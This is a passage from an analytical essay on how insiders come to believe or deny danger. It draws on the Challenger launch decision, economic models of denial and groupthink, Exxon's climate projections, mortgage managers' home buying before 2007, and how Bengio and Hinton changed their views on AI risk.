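George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, and others there heard Mulloy ask whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy later said he might have used some of those words, but only to point out what a 53-degree rule would mean for the schedule.

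Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Its managers now said that the effect of cold was uncertain, that a ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that the backup ring would seal if the main one didn't. Mason said that the tests on rings with pieces cut out had not come across clearly earlier in the evening. But those tests had been done at ordinary temperatures, so they did not address Boisjoly's worry about the cold.

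Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, his team had instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, and "we were unable to do that." He noticed the reversal only days later. In Gilovich's terms, the managers had switched from asking whether they must believe the launch was safe to asking whether they must believe it was dangerous. The evidence was too uncertain to require either belief, so the decision depended on which question they asked.

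Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. He warned Aldrich that NASA might lose some of the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the argument about the seals. He later said he considered the matter settled at his own level. Aldrich and the three other senior officials the commission asked, including the launch director, said they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

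### Normalization of deviance, or pressure to launch

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission as concluding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were dangerous. These charges are very different, because a manager who knew of the danger was consciously risking other people's lives, while one who should have known may have been careless or have deceived himself.

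In her 1996 book on the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was not a knowing gamble. She called what had happened the "normalization of deviance", a phrase that some critics now also apply to AI companies' attitude to extreme risk. Engineers see something the design does not allow for, investigate it, and conclude that it is tolerable. When the next flight goes well, they come to expect the anomaly, and only something worse will alarm them. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. According to Aerossurance, Vaughan found that actions outsiders had taken for violations complied with NASA's procedures. On her account, schedule pressure had become part of how people ordinarily judged risk, and managers did not consciously sacrifice safety to the schedule.

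The dissenters' behaviour supports her. Boisjoly's own charts that night included the reasons for continuing to fly with eroding seals, and he said those reasons had reassured him under normal conditions. McDonald, who argued against the launch late that night, had written to Marshall seven weeks earlier asking it to close the file on the erosion problem. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had also told NASA headquarters about every known case of seal damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. People who thought they were hiding a deadly fault would have been unlikely to report the damage so fully.

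But some rules do seem to have been broken. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the level above Marshall, and officials at that level apparently never learned of this one. The request to close the file also probably didn't reflect a change in technical judgment, since Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted it, was still working on a solution. When the commission asked why he wanted to close a problem he hadn't fixed, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

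The evidence for pressure is strongest at Thiokol. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", against the views of their engineers. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. The contract gave Thiokol a reason to please NASA, but also a reason to fix the seals, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might turn to a competitor if Thiokol didn't fix them. There is also some evidence of pressure at NASA. Two officials said NASA had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly less than a week later, though the man who signed it denied this. On the day of the teleconference, however, NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds. Its managers were willing to accept a delay when an established limit required one, but there was no such limit for the temperature of the seals.

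Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the night before it. By 1986 nearly everyone was used to erosion, but launching at 26 degrees was new, and the company's engineers had said plainly that this was different. Some pressure from the customer seems necessary to explain why their managers overruled them within half an hour, though it need not have been conscious. Lund's description of how the burden of proof shifted is what one would expect from motivated reasoning, but he may also have been protecting himself when he gave it.

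The shuttle's software is a useful comparison because its programmers worked for the same agency on the same schedule. Feynman found no sign that they had gradually fooled themselves. A separate group tested every program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious, even though it had harmed nobody. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because the software had such a good record.

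### When fear costs more than protection

Vaughan describes how standards can slip even if nobody wants to believe anything in particular. Two economic models instead assume that people would rather not be afraid.

George Akerlof and William Dickens published theirs in 1982 in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. As Econlib summarises it, fully rational people choose to be irrational in order to avoid an unpleasant emotion. Their example is a worker in a dangerous job. She takes the job before any protection exists, and settles on a belief about how dangerous it is. Later, safety equipment goes on sale, but by then her belief has stuck, and she buys the equipment only if it seems worth the price. A simplified version needs five quantities:

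- q is the true probability of an accident without the equipment.
- A is what an accident would cost her.
- S is the price of the equipment, which removes the danger.
- p is the probability of an accident that she lets herself believe in.
- F measures how much fear bothers her, so that believing in a probability p costs her F × p in worry.

Once the equipment is on sale, it would spare her both the accident and the worry. She therefore buys it if p × (A + F) is at least S. The least she can believe and still protect herself is p = S / (A + F). If she chooses that belief, she pays F × p in worry while she waits for the equipment, and then S to buy it. If she tells herself that there is no danger, she has no worry and buys nothing, but faces an expected loss of q × A. Denial is the cheaper choice when

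q × A < S + F × S / (A + F)

Suppose an accident would cost her $100,000 and has a 1% chance of happening, so her expected loss is $1,000. Let F be $50,000, and let the equipment cost $800. To buy it, she must believe the risk is at least 0.53%, which causes her worry equivalent to losing $267. Facing the danger then leaves her $1,067 worse off, compared with $1,000 if she denies it, so she is better off denying it even though the equipment is worth more than its price. If the equipment costs only $500, she needs to believe in a risk of just 0.33%, which causes worry equivalent to losing $167. The total is then $667, so she is better off facing the danger.

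Akerlof and Dickens used the model to argue for safety laws. If the law makes the worker buy the equipment, she can believe the job is safe and still be protected, at a total cost of $800. That is better for her than either choice she had on her own.

A new joint was the shuttle's equivalent of safety equipment, but it would take years to develop. Until then, anyone who admitted the danger would have to worry through every launch. If the model is right, such people would talk themselves out of their fear early and then be slow to support a remedy. This fits the programme's history fairly well. In October 1985, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the team redesigning the seals.

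It fits the last night less well, because protection then required only a short delay. Thiokol's first suggestion that evening was to wait until noon or the afternoon. Denial makes more sense if the managers were thinking of the consequence Mulloy mentioned, a permanent rule that might keep shuttles on the ground until spring.

Another assumption of the model is that the person who chooses the belief is the one who gets hurt. Mulloy and Lund risked their careers and consciences, but the astronauts, who risked their lives, had no chance to weigh fear against protection. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about."

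### When colleagues' denial makes the truth worse

Akerlof and Dickens's worker decides what to believe by herself. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks what happens when her prospects depend on what her colleagues believe. In his model, everyone works on a joint project and hears the same news about it. Each person's result is

θ × [α × her own effort + (1 − α) × her colleagues' average effort]

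Here θ is the value of the project, which is positive if the news is good and may be negative if it is bad, and α is the share of the result that depends on each person's own effort. People also feel pleasure or dread about what they expect to happen. After bad news, each person can accept it and stop working, or persuade herself that the news was good and carry on.

For example, suppose each person gains 100 from a good project if everybody works on it, and loses 200 from a bad one. One person's effort determines 20% of the result and lowers her payoff by 10. Her hope or dread counts for 30% of the payoff she expects, and if she denies the bad news, she fully believes that the project is good. The table shows how she fares when the news is bad.

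| | She accepts the news | She denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues accept it | 0 | −20 |
| Her colleagues deny it | −208 | −180 |

If her colleagues accept the news, they stop, and the truth is easy to bear. By denying it, she would lose 40 from her own mistaken work and 10 in effort, and gain only 30 in hope, so she accepts it too. If they deny the news and carry on, she will lose 160 whatever she does, and knowing this adds 48 in dread. She would still lose an extra 50 by denying the news, but she would replace 48 of dread with 30 of hope, a gain of 78, so she joins them. The same people could therefore settle into shared realism or shared denial. Bénabou calls this mechanism "mutually assured delusion".

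In Bénabou's account, denial spreads among colleagues only when it does harm, and it spreads most among people who cannot easily leave. When carrying on is useful even after bad news, colleagues' optimism improves a worker's prospects and makes the truth easier for her to accept. Bénabou expects denial to spread especially in projects that use new and complex technology and usually succeed but occasionally end in disaster.

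The shuttle matches that description, and Bénabou cites the Challenger inquiry as a striking record of groupthink. But the contagion depends on people being unable to stop their colleagues. On January 27, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation, since Hardy had said he would not overrule it. If the person in the example could halt the project herself, she would end up at 0 by accepting the news and at −180 by denying it, so she would have no reason to deny it. The model is more plausible for the previous four years, when most people working on the boosters could not have grounded the shuttle.

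Even then, Bénabou's model doesn't explain who kept worrying. It implies that denial tends to spread from leaders to subordinates, because a leader's mistakes hurt subordinates more than theirs hurt the leader. Yet Boisjoly and Ebeling stayed afraid while people above them did not. People in the model can differ in how much they value hope, which could be part of the reason. But they also worked daily with the damaged rings and the test results, which may have made it harder for them to think of the danger as a number on a chart.

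Bénabou also assumes that everyone receives the bad news, whereas at NASA much of it never reached the people with the final say, so Aldrich had nothing to deny. Even so, the model gives a reason to protect dissenters before there is any bad news, since once it arrives, everyone may prefer not to listen. NASA's safety and reliability staff could have been those dissenters, but according to the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference.

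## Exxon's climate forecasts and mortgage managers' own homes: what insiders believed

The Rogers Commission could ask the shuttle's managers and engineers what they had been thinking. Few industries face such an inquiry, so outsiders usually have to judge what insiders believe from public statements. Two studies used other evidence and reached opposite results. One compared Exxon's public doubts about climate change with its own scientists' forecasts and found that the scientists were much more certain than the company sounded. The other checked whether finance managers who dealt in mortgages before the crash of 2007 to 2009 had protected their own money from it, and found that they had bought more housing instead.

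### Sixteen projections of global warming

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's management committee on how carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the planet. Over the next few years, Exxon paid for measurements of carbon dioxide in the air and the ocean, and for computer models of the climate. Journalists published memos from this period in 2015, and most of the argument since then has been about their wording. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested the numbers. (Exxon became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999.)

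Researchers reviewed 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these documents and papers forecast the world's temperature over time: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. Some gave separate forecasts for high and low emissions, making 16 forecasts in all. Twelve of the 16 forecasts came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academics, and the scientists took the other four from outside research.

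In the simplest test, Supran and colleagues compared the projected and actual speed of warming in degrees per decade. They drew a straight line through each projection and another through the temperatures recorded from its publication up to 2019. Ten of the 16 projections passed, meaning the difference between the two rates was small enough to be due to chance and the forecast's own margin of error.

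That test is a little unfair to a forecaster who understands the climate but guesses wrongly how much fuel people will burn. A further test therefore divided the warming by the change in "radiative forcing", the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere traps. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so the warming that a projection implies for a doubling is

3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

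Where a document gave only concentrations of carbon dioxide, the change in forcing was

5.35 × ln(later concentration / earlier concentration)

For example, a rise in carbon dioxide from 340 to 410 parts per million adds about 1 watt per square meter. A model that predicts 0.6°C of warming from that rise implies about 2.2°C for a doubling. On this measure, 12 of the 16 projections agreed with what happened. The low end of the published accuracy range, "63 to 83%", is 10 of 16 projections on the first test. The high end is 10 of 12, which counts each graph or table once, however many scenarios it contained.

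Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and a score below zero means the forecast of no change was more accurate. The company's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. On average, the company predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the outside scientists predicted 0.19°C.

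The pass rate is the least informative of these figures, because a forecast with a wide margin of error passes more easily than a precise one. One projection from 1982 had a skill score of 82% and still narrowly failed. The projection in Black's 1977 briefing did worst, predicting so much warming that its skill score was below zero. The executives who first heard about the problem therefore got an inaccurate forecast, though the projections from the early 1980s were much better.

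Nobody in 1982 could be sure that a forecast for 2019 would come true, so an executive who doubted it then might have been reasonable. For judging honesty, how the company's projections compared with those of outside scientists matters more than how they compared with the temperatures later measured. The comparison with outside scientists shows that the company's own experts had no special reason for doubt. The company's projections had an average uncertainty of 21%, against 16% for the independent ones, and none of the company's projections allowed for the possibility that fossil fuels would cause no warming.

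### What the company told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The uncertainty was real, and some of the company's statements only gave a slanted account of it. Others are hard to reconcile with its research.

Lee Raymond, who ran Exxon from 1993 to 2005, said in 1999 that climate projections came from "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were too poor to show how 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from 450. A briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers in 1982 already included a graph implying that the higher level would bring an extra 1.3°C of warming.

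The company also claimed not to know whether people were warming the planet. Between 1979 and 1985, ten internal reports and one published paper had estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable against natural variation. Their middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the science, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected this warming. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that uncertainty limited any objective judgment of the human role.

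Raymond and the company's press office also said that scientists in the 1970s had feared a new ice age, but only about 14% of the relevant papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling. Black's briefing had included a graph of a "super-interglacial", a period hotter than any in at least 150,000 years.

### The company's reply and its critics' interests

ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are wrong. He said critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023, *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*). He added that the company's understanding had developed along with everyone else's, and that its research had produced about 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. Spitler gave this answer before the study appeared, and the company had not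 addressed the study's specifics (Michigan Public, 2023).

The reply is partly right. Exxon didn't keep its climate science secret, since five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers. But if its understanding kept pace with that of other scientists, its chief executive had no scientific basis for calling the models speculation, and the reply doesn't resolve that contradiction.

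A defence of Exxon on Econlib argues that it would have been unrealistic to expect Exxon to abandon oil and gas, given the state of climate science and the company's duties to shareholders. That may be so, but Exxon could have kept producing oil without disparaging the models. Exxon also won a 2019 trial in New York over claims that it had misled people about climate change, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*.

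Exxon's accusers have interests too. As their paper discloses, Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, testified at hearings and supported campaigns to sell fossil fuel shares. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* reports that a law firm representing several plaintiffs paid Oreskes for three and a half hours of consulting in 2017, and that Exxon had accused her of a "blatant conflict of interest". These interests give little reason to doubt the scores, which other researchers can recalculate from public documents. They give more reason for caution about the paper's claim that the company was "feigning ignorance", because temperature records can't confirm what people were thinking.

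### What the executives believed

"Exxon knew" has to mean that particular people at Exxon knew. The scientists who built the climate models clearly did. Ed Garvey, who measured carbon dioxide for Exxon in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that the scientists did good work and the corporate board didn't listen. If the board didn't listen, its members could have not known what their own employees had found, either through carelessness or because they preferred not to know.

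Raymond is the most important case. In *Steve Coll* (Breslow, 2012), an interview with a journalist who wrote a history of the company, Coll says that Raymond had a doctorate in chemical engineering, thought he could judge the science himself, and decided it was wrong. Around 2000 he told shareholders that he wasn't convinced the earth was warming. Coll thinks Raymond was sincere, largely because attacking the science made little business sense. Other oil companies opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut emissions, mainly by arguing that it was costly and unfair. About half of ExxonMobil's holdings were natural gas, which a carbon price would have helped compete with coal, and Coll thinks a price of $20 a ton would hardly have affected the company's profits.

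This argument assumes that regulation would have been mild, which looked less certain beforehand. In the late 1980s an Exxon executive, Frank Sprow, warned colleagues that a global consensus on tackling climate change could have "substantial negative impacts on Exxon". Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that a company communications plan from 1980 had already described the research as important because governments might limit the burning of fossil fuels. Raymond therefore had a motive to doubt the science, whether or not that was why he doubted it.

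If Coll is right that Raymond believed what he said, Raymond wasn't lying, but he may well have been deceiving himself. His own staff had produced some of the evidence against his view, so it was not hard to get. The evidence that he was lying is indirect. Craig (2015) writes that Exxon executives in the 1980s privately acknowledged the science as irrefutable, but that was before Raymond took charge. The New York Review of Books quotes a former manager who insisted that ExxonMobil thought climate change was real and used it as "a source of insight into exploration". That shows what some people in the company thought, and it's quite possible that their chief executive disagreed with them.

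In 2006 Exxon publicly accepted that burning fossil fuels contributes to climate change. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Exxon minimized climate change internally after conceding that fossil fuels cause it* (2023), drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation of documents from Tillerson's time, reports that executives nevertheless went on raising doubts inside the company about its dangers. They were more sceptical in private than in public, which is some evidence that they were sincere, because liars are usually more candid in private. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change* reports that the same investigation also found executives planning how to diminish concern about warming and trying to muddle unwelcome findings. They could have done this and still sincerely believed that the concern was exaggerated.

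Sprow's memo suggests how a strategy might lead to honest doubt. He proposed that any further research on the greenhouse effect should mainly serve to protect the value of the company's oil, gas and coal and to preserve its options. Sprow told the Journal that Exxon adopted this as policy. In Kunda's terms, the company had given its research a directional goal. An executive who joined later and relied on research from such a programme might have been misled without choosing to be. But the company's scientists went on publishing accurate projections in 1994, 1997 and 2003, so the policy doesn't seem to have corrupted their models.

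The tobacco industry's internal papers give stronger evidence of what insiders believed. Lawsuits made them public, as a lawsuit later did with some of OpenAI's. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The memo records a senior executive's own belief, whereas a scientist's graph in a briefing doesn't show what the managers who received it believed. But the memo couldn't show whether the heads of seven tobacco companies were lying when they told Congress in 1994 that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Coll says that the companies knew by the 1950s that smoking was dangerous, and that some of the people who later campaigned against climate science had started out working for the tobacco industry.

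### Reading beliefs from what people do

Memos are evidence of what people believed only if somebody wrote down what they thought. Revealed belief avoids this problem because it is inferred from what people do. Oil companies seem at first to be an easy case for this method, because they were preparing their own equipment for a warmer world.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015) reports that Shell announced in 1989 that it would raise a $3 billion North Sea gas platform by a metre or two because of rising seas. It also reports that in the mid-1990s Mobil's engineers designed a gas field off Nova Scotia on the assumption that warming might raise the sea by half a metre over 25 years. In 1997 Mobil said in an advertisement that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would increase. Both companies belonged at some point to a coalition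 that campaigned against limits on emissions.

ExxonMobil's spokesman answered that engineers on big projects routinely plan for many risks, "likely and unlikely". This is a better answer than it sounds. It makes sense to pay for protection whenever

chance of the damage × cost of the damage > price of the protection

An engineer might raise a platform to protect it from higher seas even if she thinks it would very probably survive without the change. If raising it costs $10 million and losing it would cost $1 billion, the company should raise it whenever the chance of losing it otherwise is above 1%. Her decision therefore shows only that she puts the chance above 1%. Mobil's half-metre allowance is several times what the sea has risen in 25 years, which suggests that its engineers were planning for a bad case. The companies behind a pipeline to Germany also had regulators in mind, and included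 protection against climate change partly to win their approval.

Mobil did apply a double standard. It thought the climate risk was serious enough to justify spending money on higher platforms at its own gas field, but argued in public that the science was too uncertain to justify spending anyone's money on cutting emissions. Even so, it could have sincerely held both positions, because it would get all the benefit of a higher platform and only a tiny share of the benefit of lower emissions.

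Raising a platform, like Midgley's hand-washing, is therefore weak evidence of belief. Buying a second house at the top of a housing boom is better evidence, because the buyer personally loses money if prices fall.

### Four hundred mortgage managers

Banks used to make home loans and keep them. By the 2000s they were bundling thousands together and selling investors claims on the repayments, a practice called securitization. Lenders who could sell a loan had less reason to check whether the borrower could repay it. In 20 large American cities, average house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%, which set off a worldwide financial crisis. A government inquiry later wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and many people concluded that Wall Street had known what was coming.

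In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this by checking what people who dealt in these bundles had done with their own homes. They took names from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced them in public property records until they had 400 people. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who priced, bought or sold securitized mortgages, at firms that included Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and Countrywide. The researchers chose middle managers over chief executives because middle managers worked closest to the loans.

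To judge whether the 400 mortgage managers bought an unusual number of houses, the study compared them with two control groups. The first was 400 equity analysts, who studied the shares of large companies other than housebuilders. They worked at similar firms and also received large bonuses, but had no inside view of mortgages. The second was 400 lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

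Cheng and colleagues looked for two forms of foresight. Under the "market timing" form, managers who saw the crash coming would have sold homes or moved to cheaper ones between 2004 and 2006. This is a lot to expect, since moving is expensive and even someone who is sure that prices will fall may not know when. Under the "cautious" form, managers would only have avoided adding to their risk, by not buying second homes or moving to more expensive houses. First homes don't count here, because people often buy them when they marry or have children, whatever they think of the market.

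The table shows how many such sales and purchases each group made per 100 homeowners.

| | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold without replacing, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold without replacing, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold without replacing, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or costlier home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or costlier home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
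| Bought a second or costlier home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers failed the market timing test because the differences in sales were small and could all have been due to chance. They also failed the cautious test, most clearly in 2005, near the top of the boom. After adjusting for age and for how many people already had several homes, the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 owners that year than the analysts did, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. They also made more purchases than the lawyers, but that gap was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

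The managers also did somewhat worse with their money. Cheng and colleagues compared what each person earned from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping their original houses and never trading. Trading cost the managers 3.8 percentage points and each control group 2.0. After adjusting for age, the managers trailed the analysts by 2.7 points and the lawyers by 1.8, though the gap with the lawyers could again have been chance. These losses look small partly because the calculation assumes that everyone also had a lot of cash.

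### Other reasons to buy a house

The managers may simply have had more to spend. Among those who bought homes, average income was 37% higher in the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the analysts. But a manager who knew that her bonuses were about to end would presumably have bought a house that was modest for her income, even if she wanted a beach house to enjoy while the money lasted. The average manager's purchase instead rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times annual income, about the same change as for the analysts. This check is rough, because the income figures come from mortgage applications and probably leave out some pay. In 2007 and 2008 the managers also sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, apparently mostly because they had lost their jobs. They seem to have expected both the house prices and their pay to last.

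The managers also do not seem to have passed the risk to their lenders. An owner who expects prices to collapse can protect herself by putting down a small deposit and walking away if the house becomes worth less than the loan. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as other buyers did, and they were no keener to buy in states where lenders struggle to pursue a borrower's other assets. With a 20% deposit, a 30% fall in price is a loss of one and a half times the deposit.

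Cheng and colleagues could not see everything the managers owned, so they might have missed some bets against housing, such as short sales of housebuilders' shares. But short-selling is costly and risky, and housebuilders' shares don't closely follow the price of any particular house. Attempts to create a market for insuring against falls in house prices had failed to attract enough traders. It would also be odd to buy a second home and then pay for protection against a fall in its price.

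The results are averages, so a minority of managers may have foreseen the crash. Most homeowners in every group bought nothing in 2005, which is also what a worried manager would have done. If a third of the managers had foreseen the crash and bought nothing, the others would have had to make 18 purchases per 100 owners to produce the average in the table, more than two and a half times the analysts' rate. That seems unlikely, but if only one in twenty had foreseen it, the figures would look almost the same as if none had.

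### Bad loans and falling prices

The most important caveat is that the managers' home purchases show what they expected house prices in general to do, but not what they thought of the securitized loans they worked with. The worst of those loans were subprime mortgages, made to people with poor credit, and the managers were not subprime borrowers. Emails that came out in lawsuits show people in similar jobs calling the products they dealt in garbage.

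A manager could have written such an email and bought a holiday home on the same day without contradicting herself. She might have expected many borrowers in a bundle to default, told investors that the bundle was sound, and still felt certain that house prices across the country would keep rising. She would then have lied about the loans without expecting a crash, much as Midgley could mislead people about the alternatives to lead while believing that exhaust was harmless. In a VoxEU article, Cheng, Raina and Xiong stress that their evidence doesn't contradict the research showing that bad incentives led Wall Street to lower its lending standards. The evidence suggests that if Wall Street did so, it didn't expect a general crash.

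This difference between the danger of one product and the danger to the whole system also explains part of the contrast with Exxon. Supran and colleagues searched an organisation's files, and a similar search of the banks found plenty of alarm. Cheng and colleagues looked at what individuals did with their own money. Their method would be hard to use on Raymond, because warming mostly harms other people, decades later, so his choice of house would not have revealed what he believed about the climate.

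### Mistaken, or fooling themselves

The home purchases are good evidence against the theory that mortgage managers as a group saw the crash coming and hid it. The purchases don't show why the managers were wrong, since people who had deceived themselves would buy homes as confidently as people who had made an honest mistake. The managers may even have judged reasonably and been unlucky. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who weighed all the information available to the managers might still have missed the bubble.

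If wishful thinking caused the mistakes, the managers with the most to gain from the boom should have been the most mistaken, and to some extent they were. Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that created and sold the mortgage products and 239 for firms that invested in them. Managers at the selling firms did about 6 percentage points worse when trading their own homes than managers at the investing firms. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis did nearly 7 points worse than those at the firms that came through best. If managers at the selling firms had known that the products were bad and the housing market was going to fall, they should have done better than managers at the investing firms.

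But these people, unlike the debaters, were not assigned their roles at random. People who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to sell mortgages, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that firms may even prefer to hire optimists because they cost less to motivate. Managers who argued for mortgages every day could also have persuaded themselves, as the debaters did, without particularly wanting house prices to rise. Or optimism may have spread between colleagues, as in Bénabou's model, which Cheng and colleagues mention as one possibility. Managers in southern California, where the boom was much bigger than in New York, were especially eager to buy homes in 2004 and 2005, which would fit any of these explanations.

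The right remedy depends on why bankers took the risk. After the crisis, many reformers wanted bankers to hold more of their own firms' risk, so that they would suffer from a collapse and try to prevent one. That should work on someone who knows the danger and ignores it because other people will pay. It would do much less for managers like these, who had already put their own money into housing and lost some of it.

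## Bengio, Hinton and LeCun: AI researchers who changed their minds and one who did not

Asking when AI researchers changed their minds about the danger, and what else was changing at the time, is more useful than looking at their investments. Nobody can collect on a bet on human extinction, so investments are weak evidence of whether researchers expect their work to end in disaster.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning trains large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, and it underlies today's AI. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton began to warn that machines more capable than people might escape human control, which could lead to human extinction. LeCun has always rejected this warning.

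### What Bengio believed before ChatGPT

In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio described how he changed his mind. He had worked in AI since 1986 and for most of that time gave no thought to harmful uses, because his results seemed so far from human abilities. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that advanced AI could be catastrophic if its behaviour departs from what people intend. Bengio followed the argument intellectually but went on feeling good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

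He had reasons for not worrying, which he says were common among his colleagues:

- Human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening.
- Society would enjoy large benefits from AI well before it became dangerous.
- AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current systems, so it was hard to design safety measures for it yet.

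OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had spent years trying to give neural networks this ability, and had argued in his papers that they lacked some of what it required. Yet OpenAI had probably made GPT-4 mostly by using more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had also been working for two years on a method he thought might close the remaining gap.

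He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. That spring he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

### Why 2023, and why not 2019

Bengio had as strong a motive to think well of AI in 2023 as in 2022, so his interests can't explain why he changed his mind when he did. He also kept his posts. In an interview after ChatGPT came out, the podcast ACM ByteCast still introduced him as a professor at the Université de Montréal and the scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he founded. But the evidence had changed a great deal. His three reassuring arguments all assumed that human-level AI was far away, so a shorter estimate of when it would arrive undermined all of them.

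Changing his mind also hurt Bengio, who writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something very destructive. This suggests that the evidence outweighed his wish to believe AI would turn out fine.

But the new evidence doesn't explain why Bengio had done so little with an argument he already understood. Russell's case did not depend on any chatbot. In April 2026 Bengio told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had known of the worry about losing control for more than a decade, partly through his student David Krueger. Nobody knew how to make an advanced AI agent controllable in 2019 either, and Bengio could have learned that at the time from the same material he read in 2023. Even a danger several decades away may be worth working on early if the solution could take that long.

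Bengio thinks a motive kept him from changing his mind sooner. He told Wiblin that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was remote, because he was trying to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He said money had nothing to do with it.

His search for ChatGPT's failures could be a sign of the same motive, but competent researchers look for failures in any new system. He can't have been very determined to resist, because he was won over within two months, though he could have kept finding mistakes in chatbots for years.

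Testing whether a motive delayed him would require comparing him with people who read Russell's book in 2019, knew as much about neural networks and had no stake in them. If they also thought the problem could wait, he probably judged reasonably on what was known. But there can't be many such people, and surveys of AI researchers don't provide this comparison, because most of those who answer have made their careers in the field.

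The most plausible reading is that a wish to feel good at first kept him from paying attention to the risk, and that new evidence later changed his estimate of it. In 2019 he could honestly have thought that human-level AI was far off, but that belief alone doesn't easily explain why he didn't read about the problem.

### Hinton and Google

Hinton changed his mind more abruptly. He told MIT Technology Review that "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought that computer models weren't as powerful as the human brain.

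His main argument was that many copies of a neural network can learn different things at the same time and share them instantly. He told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. People have to explain things to each other, and Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, notes that speech carries only about 39 bits a second.

Like Russell's argument, this one was partly available earlier. Hinton had always known that computers can copy files, but not that digital networks would do so well so soon. He told CBS News in 2025 that he hadn't expected to get this far in only 40 years, according to TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*.

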